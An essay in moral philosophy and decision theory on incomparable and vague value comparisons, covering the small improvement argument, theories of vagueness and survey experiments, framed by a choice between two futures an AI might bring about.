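# Vagueness, incomparability and hard choices in evaluating unprecedented options

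## What it means for values to leave a choice unsettled

In moral philosophy and decision theory, a choice is unsettled when the relevant values don't determine a single verdict, even for someone who knows every relevant fact. Philosophers have mostly argued about these choices using small examples, such as two careers, two desserts, or a poet and a novelist up for the same prize. Very capable AI makes the problem more important, because it could offer people options that nobody has ever had to judge.

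Suppose an AI could bring about either of two futures, but not both. In the first, P, people live much longer lives of a familiar kind, with several centuries of work, friendship, music and meals. In the second, Q, people live about as long as they do now but have senses and emotions that no one has ever had. The people who must decide know everything about both futures, including (we assume for now) what the new experiences feel like. After years of thought, they still can't say that either future is better, but they don't believe that the two are exactly equally good.

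### Five reasons why a choice can be hard

People call choices hard for at least five different reasons, and only one of the five makes a choice unsettled.

Often a choice is hard because the chooser lacks facts. For example, a patient may have to take one of two drugs when nobody knows yet which one works against her illness. A good clinical trial would end the difficulty.

A chooser can also know the facts but be unsure which values are right. A donor deciding whether to fund a children's ward or a campaign against a cruel farming practice may not know how much animal suffering counts. If it counts as much as human suffering, the campaign should get the money; if it counts for very little, the ward should. Each answer to the moral question would settle the choice.

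Disagreement can also leave a choice unsettled. If a town can afford either a library or a swimming pool, and half the residents want each, the choice is hard for them to make together even though none of them finds it hard individually.

Regret is poor evidence that values leave a choice unsettled, because a choice can be painful even when the right option is clear. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, gives the example of cutting off your arm to save your life, which is dreadful but clearly right. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) give a milder example in *Incommensurable Values*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla and chooses two scoops of it over one of chocolate may still feel a loss, because no amount of vanilla replaces chocolate.

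In the remaining case, there is no verdict to find. The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose during the war between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother, who depended on him. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that perfect forecasts would not have helped. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would add to the fight and how much better off his mother would be with him at home, he would still have to work out how to weigh one against the other.

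The choice between P and Q is the same kind of choice as the student's. The other difficulties are absent because the story stipulates that the people deciding know the facts, have no doubts about their values, agree with one another, and would gladly live in either future.

Writers on AI sometimes treat disagreement and the lack of a verdict as the same problem. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies Chang's account, which she developed for a single person or authority, to groups of stakeholders with different interests and unequal power. That suits a paper about the politics of building AI systems, but the two problems need different remedies. A vote helps the town because its residents have preferences to count. If every voter were in the position of Sartre's student, the vote would only add up guesses. Wang separates the two problems with a thought experiment in which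 all the experts on ethics agree about which values matter and how to combine them, and feel certain about it. They also agree that no single set of precise weights is correct. Some options therefore still have no ranking, even though the experts have nothing left to learn or negotiate.

Epistemicists deny that such cases exist. They hold that the student's values do rank his two options but that he can't find out how, which would make his problem one of ignorance after all. Wang counts this as a minority position, though it has serious defenders.

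The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes ignorance from a real gap in a person's preferences by asking how many ways she could rank a pair of options she hasn't ranked. If there is exactly one way, the ranking was already there and she needs more information or reflection. The choice is unsettled if there are several ways or none. With several, nothing determines which ranking she will end up with. There may be none for someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

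### Better, worse, equally good

The relation "at least as good as", which logicians write ≽, is enough to define the others. P may or may not be at least as good as Q, and Q may or may not be at least as good as P, which gives four combinations.

| Is P at least as good as Q? | Is Q at least as good as P? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | P is better |
| No | Yes | P is worse |
| Yes | Yes | P and Q are equally good |
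| No | No | Neither is better, and they are not equally good |

Completeness is the assumption that the case in the bottom row never occurs. In symbols, for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

"Equally good" here means exactly equal, or tied. A tie settles how the options compare, so a tied choice is not unsettled. Let P+ be P with a small improvement, such as one more healthy year for everybody. If P and Q were tied, P+ would be better than Q, but the people in the example don't think it is.

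The table allows only a yes or no answer to each question. If "at least as good as" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases as "bald" does, then for some pairs neither answer is true. "Unsettled" is a wider term that also covers those pairs.

How plausible completeness is depends on the options and on what "preference" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the assumption is fairly compelling for a set of investment portfolios, but much less so for a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Some economists define a preference as whatever a person chooses. On that definition completeness holds automatically, because people always end up doing something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and a person can choose without having made any such judgement.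 For example, the fact that the student eventually chose one option doesn't show that he thought it was better.

A comparison also has to be made in some respect, which Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls the covering consideration. One stick can be greater than another in length or in mass, but it can't simply be greater, and she thinks the same holds for "better". P is better than Q with respect to years lived, while Q is better with respect to the range of experience. Neither fact settles which future is better overall for the people living in it, which is the question the deciders face.

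Some philosophers reply that things can be compared simply in terms of "value", since a human life is surely more valuable than a good dinner. Chang answers with the example of an emergency room doctor who could usefully work twenty hours a day but works sixteen, and spends some of the remaining time on decent meals. The doctor has not misjudged the value of life. She is arranging a whole life, which calls for a balance of things, and when that balance is the consideration, the dinner sometimes matters more.

 

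Some choices look unsettled only because nobody has named the covering consideration, the respect in which the options are being compared. Naming it settles those choices. The deciders have named it for P and Q but still cannot choose between them.

### One number for each option

Economists and AI researchers usually represent preferences with a utility function, a rule u that gives every option one number. The function represents a ranking if u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when B is at least as good as A.

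Giving every option a number makes the ranking complete, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Once P and Q each have a number, one of them counts as at least as good as the other, and the bottom row of the table is empty. Conversely, a finite set of options can be numbered if the ranking is complete and transitive, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. One can line the options up from worst to best, let tied options share a place, and number the places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory states both results as one theorem: a utility function for a finite set of options exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

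The theorem requires only that the numbers put the options in the right order, so 1, 2, 3 will do as well as 1, 50, 51. Measuring how much better one option is than another takes more information, usually a record of the person's preferences between lotteries. Someone who denies that any utility function can cover both P and Q is therefore making a strong claim. She denies that they have any order, not just that there is a unit of goodness in which to measure them.

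### "Incommensurable" and "incomparable"

The literature's main technical term, "incommensurable", blurs this difference between having no unit and having no order. The Pythagoreans first used it for the side and the diagonal of a square, because no ratio of whole numbers relates the two lengths. Aristotle extended the idea to values that lack a common unit. Chang counts six uses in modern ethics. In one, which she finds in the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, two values are incommensurable when they can't both be fully realised in the world, as with justice and mercy. In another, any amount of one value outranks every amount of the other.

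Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things that lack a common unit of measure. A choice between such things can be easy. No common unit measures what an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, but the achievement plainly contributes more. She calls two options incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them under the covering consideration. A positive relation specifies how two things compare ("P is better than Q"), not merely how they don't ("P is not better than Q").

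The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) shaped much of the later debate, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. He uses "incomparable" as a synonym. In the 2025 *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, Andersson and Hsieh use "incommensurable" in Raz's sense and "incomparable" in Chang's. An earlier version of the entry applied "incommensurable" to abstract values such as liberty and equality, so the term's meaning depends on which version one reads.

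From here on, "incommensurable" and "incomparable" have their 2025 meanings. Two options are incommensurable when they fall in the bottom row of the table, and incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. Incommensurable options can be comparable only if there is a positive value relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang believes there is one and calls it parity.

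Both words apply to options, not to the values behind them. Wang uses fruit to show why. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may rank three apples and four oranges above one apple and seven oranges, be indifferent between the bundles, or have no ranking of them. The difference in kind doesn't determine which. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on aligning AI with human values, concludes too quickly that if Berlin is right that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. The conclusion follows if some options have no order, but neither the number of values nor the lack of a common measure is enough to show that such options exist.

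### Why a maximising system always has an answer

Many AI systems choose by maximising a number, so they rank any two options as better, worse or equal, even when the values they are meant to follow don't settle how the options compare. Suppose engineers score the two futures out of ten. P gets 9 for length of life and 2 for new experience, while Q gets 3 and 8. The system multiplies each score by a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and picks the higher total. With a weight of 0.51 on length, P wins by 5.57 to 5.45. With 0.49, Q wins by 5.55 to 5.43. At exactly 0.5, the system reports a tie. No weight makes it report that the values fail to rank the two. If human values allow any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, then whoever set the weight made the choice, and the output doesn't show this.

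Self-driving cars already work roughly this way. The planning software picks a trajectory by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and engineers set the weights through test scenarios. Wang remarks that nobody claims these weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

A reward or utility function treats every pair of options as ranked, even when it is learned from people rather than specified by hand, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their example of a pair that someone may be unable to rank is staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The training data have the same assumption built in. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean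 Utilities*, describe the usual procedure, in which developers show a person two answers from a language model and ask which is better. She has to pick one and cannot answer that she can't compare them. She may pick the other if she sees the same pair on another day, and the system learning from her will treat the reversal as a lapse in her rationality.

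## Vague words and borderline cases

One possible reason nobody can rank P and Q is that "better" is vague, which means it has borderline cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man 1.8 metres tall, for instance, is a borderline case of "tall".

Some cases are borderline only because people have used a crude method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can work out his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive, she can try a chart of weight for height. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the question. The people choosing between P and Q already know all the facts, so if vagueness is their problem, it must be absolute. Unfamiliar things tend to produce absolute borderline cases because speakers have never needed to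 work out how their words apply to such things.

### The sorites paradox

Borderline cases lead to a paradox that historians usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name, "sorites", comes from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out roughly like this:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
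2. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
3. If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
4. The premises continue in the same way up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million grains do not.
5. Therefore, a million grains do not make a heap.

The conclusion is false, yet every premise looks true, and each step uses only the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". The argument also works backwards. If a million grains make a heap, and taking one grain away never destroys a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

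The same argument applies to value words. For example, a woman might have good friends, interesting work and enough money, but be in severe pain for one minute a day.

1. She is flourishing with one minute of pain a day.
2. For any number n, if she is flourishing with n minutes of pain a day, she is also flourishing with n + 1.
3. Therefore, she is flourishing with 960 minutes of pain a day, which is all sixteen of her waking hours.

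Rejecting premise 2 is the natural response, but in ordinary logic it means accepting that at some point a single extra minute of pain ends her flourishing, which is also hard to believe. "Better" has the same problem. P would clearly be worse than Q if the lives in P were very short, and might clearly be better if they were long enough, but nobody can say which added day of life would make P better than Q.

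### Three theories of vagueness

Suppose P and Q are hard to rank only because "better" is vague, so that any exact meaning of the word would rank them. The philosopher John Broome thinks this is true of incommensurable options in general. What we should then say about P and Q depends on what vagueness is.

Epistemicists attribute every borderline case to ignorance, as they do the difficulty facing Sartre's student. They hold that there is an exact number of minutes at which the woman stops flourishing, so premise 2 is false, but nobody can find out the number. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, holds that the boundary depends on how people use the word. Suppose the boundary is at 212 minutes and somebody guesses 212. If speakers had used "flourishing" slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 211, and the guesser would probably still have said 212. The guess is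 right by luck, so it isn't knowledge. On this view, the deciders likewise can never know how P and Q compare.

The main objection to epistemicism is that people use "flourishing" loosely, and it seems incredible that such loose usage picks out one particular minute as the boundary. Epistemicists also can't describe the rule by which usage determines the boundary, and that rule seems as unknowable as the boundary itself. The advantage of their view is that it keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false.

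Supervaluationists think instead that speakers have never settled on an exact meaning for a vague word. The word has many sharpenings, which are admissible ways of making it precise. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Suppose "better" has just two sharpenings, one that puts a weight of 0.51 on length of life and one that puts a weight of 0.49 on it. With the scores used earlier, P is better on the first sharpening and Q is better on the second. So "P is better" and "Q is better" are each neither true nor false. But "P is better or Q is better" is true, because it is true on both sharpenings. If a weight of exactly 0.5 is also admissible, P and Q are tied on that sharpening, so the true statement becomes "P is better, or Q is better, or they are tied".

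Critics object to these "or" statements because it is odd for "A or B" to be true when neither A nor B is. The solution to the sorites has the same oddity. On every sharpening, some minute ends the woman's flourishing, so it is true that there is such a minute, but it is not true of any particular minute that it is the one. A supervaluationist who says this sounds a lot like an epistemicist, but holds that there is no fact, even a hidden one, about which minute it is.

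A third group of philosophers think that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. As the woman's pain increases, "she is flourishing" gradually becomes less true. Each step of the argument is almost true, say to degree 0.999, which explains why we accept it. But the small losses of truth add up over 959 steps, and by the end "she is flourishing" is wholly false. For P and Q, "P is better" and "Q is better" might each be true to degree 0.5.

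Degree theories run into trouble when we combine statements. On the usual rules, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its halves, so "P is better than Q and Q is better than P" can be true to degree 0.5, even though it contradicts itself and should get 0. Chang notes, in her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), that critics have uniformly rejected degree theories because the theories lose logical connections like this one. Dorothy Edgington avoids the problem by having degrees of truth follow the rules of probability. But there is still a sharp line between the last minute at which "she is flourishing" is wholly true and the first at which it is slightly less true. Supervaluationists have a similar difficulty, because "admissible" has borderline cases too.

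### Is morality itself vague?

Borderline cases of colour rarely bother people. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) gives the example of Kidd's Orange Red, an apple whose breeder couldn't decide what colour it was. Moral borderline cases bother us much more. A father may look away from his two-year-old in a park for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for thirty seconds, or thirty-one. It may be wrong to cut off someone's arm to save one life and right to do it to save a billion, with no exact number of lives at which it becomes right.

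Schoenfield argues that if there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, then this vagueness lies in those facts, meaning that it would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. She argues by elimination, using an imagined community, Liberal, whose members speak as we do except that they readily call a fifty-second lapse of attention "permissible". Their word means either the same as ours or something slightly different.

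To show what follows if small differences in usage do change a word's meaning, Schoenfield describes a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. An anthropologist brings them detailed survey data on how their neighbours use the word "permissible". They study the data, discover that the word definitely covers their case, and stop worrying. Consulting usage data would be a sensible way to find out whether a man counts as bald, but it is an absurd way to settle a moral question.

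Now suppose the meaning stays the same. Then something other than usage must keep it fixed. If the word still has borderline cases, people couldn't remove them by agreeing about every case, and Schoenfield concludes that morality itself must be vague. She rejects Williamson's epistemicism for the same reason she rejects the view that usage changes the meaning, because his explanation of our ignorance relies on boundaries that move with usage.

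Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that a moral word can have a stable meaning even if its vagueness is only a matter of language. On this account, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to blame people for doing what we call wrong. The Liberals also blame people for what they call wrong, so their word means the same as ours even if they apply it to different acts. But several precise properties may fit that role equally well, and cutting off an arm to save five people might have some of them but not others. Nothing determines which of these properties "wrong" refers to.

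Sud also thinks Schoenfield's test for vagueness in the world is too easy to pass. Suppose physicists introduce the words "elecuark" and "quarton" and stipulate that one means *electron* and the other *quark*, without saying which is which. Claims in this language would be indeterminate even if the physical world were perfectly exact.

I think Sud's reply works only for someone who will accept many exact properties, each with an equal claim to be wrongness. That is an odd view for a believer in moral facts, but vague moral facts are odd too, and Schoenfield allows that some readers will give up moral realism instead. Others defend the options she eliminates. Wen argues that a modest moral realist can let the meaning of moral words shift with usage, and Hawthorne (2022) defends epistemicism in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*. Giving up realism may not help much either. *The Problem of Ethical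 Vagueness for Expressivism* argues that vagueness is also a problem for expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes.

Schoenfield and Sud at least agree that no survey of how people use "better" would settle the choice between P and Q.

### Acting on a borderline case

An epistemicist will advise someone facing a borderline case to treat it like any other kind of ignorance. If a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", its owner doesn't know that it is seaworthy and should keep it in port, because drowning the passengers would be far worse than losing their fares. Similarly, if choosing P by mistake would harm people much more than choosing Q by mistake, the deciders should choose Q, even if P is slightly more likely to be better. They shouldn't spend money on further research, since nobody can discover the boundary.

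On a degree theory, the natural advice is to weight each consideration by how true it is. This resembles hedging, except that the decider isn't ignorant of anything. It also brings back a precision that nobody can justify. If "P is better" is true to degree 0.51 and "Q is better" to degree 0.49, with equal amounts at stake, the decider must choose P and would need to defend those figures to the second decimal place.

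Someone who thinks there are several admissible verdicts, and no hidden fact about which is right, needs a different rule. Williams offers one in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) and again in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (2016). His main example is a woman called Alpha who will soon step into a machine that scrambles her mind and body. It is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who steps out, will be Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a holiday now in exchange for hard labour by Omega later. This is a good bargain if Alpha is Omega, but if she isn't, accepting it would force someone else to do hard labour in exchange for her holiday.

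Williams calls an act weakly permissible if it isn't definitely wrong. Taking the deal is weakly permissible because it is right on some ways of resolving the question, so no neutral observer can condemn it. Alpha has to make a judgement without any grounds for it, but once she has made it she must stick to it. Suppose she accepts the deal, and the broker then says she will get more luxuries whatever she does, but must choose whether Omega or Beta works for them. Beta is definitely not Alpha and would have to do much less work. Choosing Beta is right only if Alpha isn't Omega, while the first deal was right only if she is. No way of resolving the question makes both choices right, so the combination is definitely wrong.

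Williams adds that people should avoid indeterminacy when they can. If Alpha could do the labour herself before entering the machine, she should, because that is definitely permissible. The deciders in the story cannot avoid indeterminacy this way, since P and Q are their only options.

His rule asks people to form a belief that the evidence doesn't support. The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford thought this was always wrong, but William James allowed it when a choice is momentous and can't be avoided. Alpha could perhaps act as if she were Omega without believing it. Williams doubts that this differs much from believing it, because her later choices would have to match those of someone who did.

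### Chang's objection

Chang thinks that vagueness is the least plausible explanation of hard choices. If the actor Jason Statham is a borderline case of "bald", we can stipulate that he is bald, and there is nothing further to find out. But if you are choosing between careers in investment banking and interior design, and you stipulate that banking is better, the question of how the two careers compare is still open. Chang calls what is left over a "resolutional remainder". She argues that if hard choices were just cases of vagueness, any arbitrary stipulation would settle them, and it would be a mystery why they are hard.

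The objection doesn't apply to epistemicism. If there is a hidden fact about which career is better, a stipulation can get it wrong, so the question stays open. Chang's separate complaint about epistemicism is that she finds it hard to believe there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make a career the better one.

Williams replies that baldness is a misleading example because nothing depends on it. Alpha's choice is a borderline case with no conflict of values, yet tossing a coin over who does the forced labour seems callous, and she would keep worrying about whether she did right. Williams explains that she would worry because she knows that someone else in her position, deciding in the same groundless way, could have reached the opposite answer. She has to regard that answer as wrong, and therefore her own method as unreliable. A person who thinks she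 formed a belief unreliably will keep wanting to reopen the question.

Chang answers that a remainder can exist even when the stakes are low and nobody is troubled. Suppose a teacher has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, and she stipulates that it is Timmy's. She may not care at all, but her stipulation doesn't make Timmy's painting more beautiful than Tommy's.

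I think this is right about the paintings, but it doesn't show that vagueness is different, because stipulation doesn't settle ordinary borderline cases either. Suppose someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, and it is unclear whether he has been decapitated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" only changes the subject. Likewise, if we stipulate that Statham is bald, we give "bald" a new meaning, and whether he was bald in the old sense is as open as before. We don't notice this because we don't care whether he was. Chang expects her opponents to say that moral vagueness resists stipulation, and replies that vagueness would then not help explain hard choices. But it would still explain why knowing all the facts doesn't produce a verdict.

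Her other argument is about which choices people may make over time. Suppose you choose design over banking, and then can swap design for the same banking job without its year-end bonus. If both choices are hard, and you may resolve each one as you like, you can end up with a worse job than one you turned down. Supervaluationists call this a mistake, because no single sharpening ranks design above banking and also ranks banking without the bonus above design. Chang thinks it can be rational, since people are free to change the direction of their lives even if they lose something by it.

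People who change careers have usually learned something, for example that they find design lonely, and a supervaluationist can allow for that because the facts about the options have changed. Chang needs a case in which the person has learned nothing and still reverses the choice. It is much less obvious that someone who gives up a bonus in such a case has made no mistake.

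## The small improvement argument and how people respond to it

Most philosophers who think that values can fail to rank two options rely on a short argument about small improvements. The people choosing between P and Q already used it when they concluded that the two futures aren't tied, since P+, the slightly improved version of P, didn't seem better than Q.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang sets out the argument with two desserts. You are offered apple pie or lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both and judge that neither tastes better. Then you add whipped cream to the pie.

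1. The pie doesn't taste better than the sorbet, and the sorbet doesn't taste better than the pie.
2. The pie with cream tastes better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
4. Suppose the plain pie and the sorbet taste equally good. Then anything that tastes better than the plain pie also tastes better than the sorbet, so the pie with cream does.
5. That contradicts line 3, so the plain pie and the sorbet don't taste equally good.
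6. Therefore neither dessert tastes better, and they don't taste equally good.

The first three lines are judgements. The rest follows by logic and one principle, used in line 4, which Chang calls the Substitutability of Equality: if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. Likewise, if two sticks are equally long, anything longer than one is longer than the other.

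The conclusion is that the desserts are incommensurable. It doesn't follow that they are incomparable, and Chang thinks they aren't.

The small improvement argument grew out of a test that Leonard Savage, a founder of decision theory, used in 1954. He added a small bonus to find out whether someone prefers one option or is indifferent. Ronald de Sousa turned the test into an argument in 1974, with the example of a woman who has no preference between keeping her virtue and taking $1,000 to give it up. When the offer rises to $1,500, which she would obviously rather have than $1,000, she still has no preference between the money and her virtue. De Sousa concluded that the options were incomparable. Derek Parfit, who used a similar argument in the 1980s, preferred to call such options only roughly comparable. Raz applied the argument to careers. *Hard cases of comparison* (Messerli and Reuter,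 2016) gives a version adapted from his, in which two extra days of holiday make a lawyer's career better than it was, but still not better than an artist's.

Chang adds that the improvement has to count under the covering consideration, a condition some earlier versions neglected. A dollar taped to the plate doesn't make the pie taste better, so we learn nothing from it about how the desserts compare in taste.

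### Ignorance and borderline cases

One objection to the argument is that people who make the three judgements are overconfident. Donald Regan holds that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all three, and that she should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare.

Chang chose desserts to answer this objection. You can be wrong about which career is better, but you are the authority on what tastes better to you, give or take a margin of error. The same is true of some serious choices, such as one between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. If the improvement from the cream might fall within the margin of error, you can add more cream until the pie is definitely better than it was.

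Adding cream doesn't remove the worry, though. Comparing a pie with a sorbet is much harder than telling that a pie has improved, so it may have a much wider margin of error. An improvement can be large enough to notice in the pie but too small to make a detectable difference when comparing it with the sorbet. Someone who had a complete ranking of desserts but knew it only roughly would therefore make exactly the judgements in lines 2 and 3. Chang needs the further claim that "neither tastes better to me" is a verdict rather than a failure to reach one. That is plausible for taste, where there seems to be nothing for a hidden ranking to consist in, but less plausible for careers.

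For choices outside our authority, Chang says that we need practical certainty, not knowledge. The required confidence rises with the stakes. Your confidence that you turned off the kitchen lights can be enough for you to keep walking to work, but the same confidence wouldn't be enough if you were wondering whether you had left a baby in a hot car. By this standard, the people choosing between P and Q need to be far surer than the diner before they conclude that neither future is better.

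Another objection is that the judgements concern borderline cases. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that arises because "better", "worse" and "equally good" are vague.

The scores used earlier show how this could happen. Suppose P+ scores 9.1 for length of life, where P scores 9. On a sharpening of "better" that gives length a weight of 0.51, P+ beats Q by 5.62 to 5.45. On one with a weight of 0.49, Q beats P+ by 5.55 to 5.48. So "P+ is not better than Q" is false on the first sharpening and true on the second. A supervaluationist would conclude that it is neither true nor false, and so that the argument has a premise that isn't true.

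A supervaluationist can repair the premise by weakening it to "it is not true that P+ is better than Q". But this also weakens the conclusion to the claim that none of the three verdicts (P is better, Q is better, they are equally good) is true, which supervaluationists already accept without admitting a gap in the ranking. An epistemicist rejects the argument because, if the hard judgements concern borderline cases, at least one of them is false, and nobody can know which.

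Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, defends the vagueness account while admitting that it has remained unpopular. The account still limits what the small improvement argument can show on its own. The argument rules out a tie that everyone could recognise. To establish a real gap in the ranking, its defenders also need an argument against vagueness, such as Chang's claim that we can't settle hard choices by stipulation.

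Philosophers also dispute whether anyone has reason to accept all the premises together. *Essays on value, preference and freedom* grants that there may be reasons to believe each one, but argues that these reasons conflict. Carlson replies in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one premise avoids the conflict.

### Running the argument backwards

Someone who accepts the three judgements doesn't have to give up completeness. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the same judgements can be used against transitivity. If every pair of options is ranked, P and Q must be equally good, since neither is better. P+ is better than P, and P is as good as Q, yet P+ isn't better than Q. So being better than one of two equally good things doesn't guarantee being better than the other.

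The three judgements, completeness and transitivity can't all be right, but we can't determine from the argument which to reject. Messerli and Reuter thought they had a version that didn't need transitivity, because it replaces one of two equal options with the other. Raleigh replies that this replacement is the principle in dispute. Logic allows us to swap two names for the same thing, but a pie and a sorbet that taste equally good are different things, so logic alone doesn't allow us to replace one with the other.

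Raleigh thinks that we have to compare the independent arguments for completeness and transitivity, and that these are far from settled. The best-known defence of transitivity is that a trader could lead someone whose preferences aren't transitive through a series of swaps that leaves her poorer. But this defence assumes completeness, so we can't use it to decide which of the two to keep. Larry Temkin and others think that an option's value may depend on what we compare it with, which would make failures of transitivity less strange. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity.

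The case for keeping transitivity is stronger here, because if P and Q are exactly equal in value, it is hard to see how something could be better than one and not the other. Someone who rejects transitivity and still calls P and Q "equally good" seems to mean something looser, such as "close enough that neither is better". Rejecting transitivity wouldn't make a utility function possible either, because a utility function requires a ranking that is both complete and transitive.

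### Asking people

Philosophers made these judgements about invented examples for decades before anyone checked whether other people share them. Messerli and Reuter recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked 99 people to choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist, and 42 said that neither was better. Of those 42, 33 gave the same answer after the lawyer's job gained two extra days of holiday. By contrast, when people compared jobs at two similar law firms, 85% of those who had called the firms neither better nor worse preferred the firm that then offered the extra holiday.

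That difference is good evidence that people don't treat hard choices as ties. It is weaker evidence that their values don't rank the options, since people with only a rough sense of their own preferences would also ignore two days of holiday when comparing careers. Messerli and Reuter find it implausible that so many people would still fail to detect a preference after the improvement, but we should expect this if people's margin of error in judging their preferences is larger than the value of two days of holiday.

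Of the 33 people, 20 then said that the lawyer's job with extra holiday was better than the same job without it, and so made all three judgements in the argument. That was a majority of the 33, though not significantly more than half, and a fifth of the 99 people who started. A second study compared a weekly evening with friends to weekly sport and used a dollar as the improvement. Of those who reached its last question, 71% made all three judgements.

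Messerli and Reuter describe these people as violating transitivity, and Raz too treated a failure of transitivity as the test of incommensurability. The principle these people break is negative transitivity, so the description is less of an accusation of irrationality than it sounds. Negative transitivity says that if P+ isn't better than Q, and Q isn't better than P, then P+ isn't better than P. A ranking breaks it whenever it leaves two options unranked and still leaves them unranked after a small improvement to one. Suppose someone calls one future better than another only if it scores at least as high on both length of life and new experience, and higher on one of them. She can rank P+ above P without ranking either against Q. Her ranking is incomplete, but it is transitive in the ordinary sense, because whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C.

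Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people regard the options in a hard choice as incomparable. They asked 155 people about careers in law and architecture, and 71 said that neither was better. Those 71 then said how much holidays mattered to them and how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the careers (about nine on average). Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, the holidays alone would decide the choice, so people who cared more about holidays would need fewer extra days. They found almost no correlation between the two answers (r = −0.07) and concluded that people were comparing the careers.

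The test doesn't support that conclusion. If the careers are roughly comparable, people who love holidays should still need fewer of them, because each day adds more to the career's value for them. Both theories predict a negative correlation, so its absence doesn't favour either. The answer scale also ran from 0 to 21 days, so people couldn't answer that no number of holidays would be enough. And two options can be incomparable even if a large enough improvement to one would make it better than the other. With the two sharpenings used above, P and Q are unranked, but raising P's score for length from 9 to 9.3 ranks it above Q on both sharpenings.

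### When the judgements change

In a follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) let people supply their own hard choices. They asked 151 people to name a pair of drinks, events or courses of study where they couldn't tell which was better. They then discounted one option by 5%. People who still said that neither was better went on to compare the discounted option with the same option at full price. A separate group of 103 people answered only this last question.

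| Choice | Still neither better after the discount | Of those, discounted option better than the same option at full price | Separate group: discounted option better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 38% | 6 of 21 | 85% |
| Events | 37% | 3 of 14 | 91% |
| Courses of study | 51% | 17 of 29 | 89% |

Only 26 of the 151 people made all three judgements. Reuter and Messerli, who also asked whether people would toss a coin, conclude that most people complete the pattern only when a choice is important. Their statistics are less clear than this conclusion suggests. They say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the p-values they report for the difference between courses and drinks (0.035) and between courses and events (0.022) are uncorrected. Doubling them, the usual correction for two comparisons, leaves only the difference between courses and events below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

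A second study varied only how long people would live in one of two countries, with an extra dollar a week as the improvement. The pattern appeared in 13 of 39 people for a one-year stay and 22 of 42 for a 25-year stay, a difference that could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.084). The longer stay also raises the total bonus from $52 to about $1,300, so the size of the bonus may explain the difference, rather than the importance of the choice. The discounts have the same problem, because 5% off a degree is worth far more than 5% off a coffee.

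The separate group's answers are the most useful result, because they show that nearly everyone thinks a discounted coffee is better than the same coffee at full price unless they have just faced a hard choice. Reuter and Messerli suggest that people sort options into broad classes when comparing them, and then keep ignoring differences too small to move an option into another class. Chang's condition suggests another explanation, which is that people who have been comparing tea with coffee may still be thinking about the drinks, and a discount doesn't improve those. Either way, the results don't cast much doubt on the judgement that P+ is better than P, which people can make by comparing only those two options.

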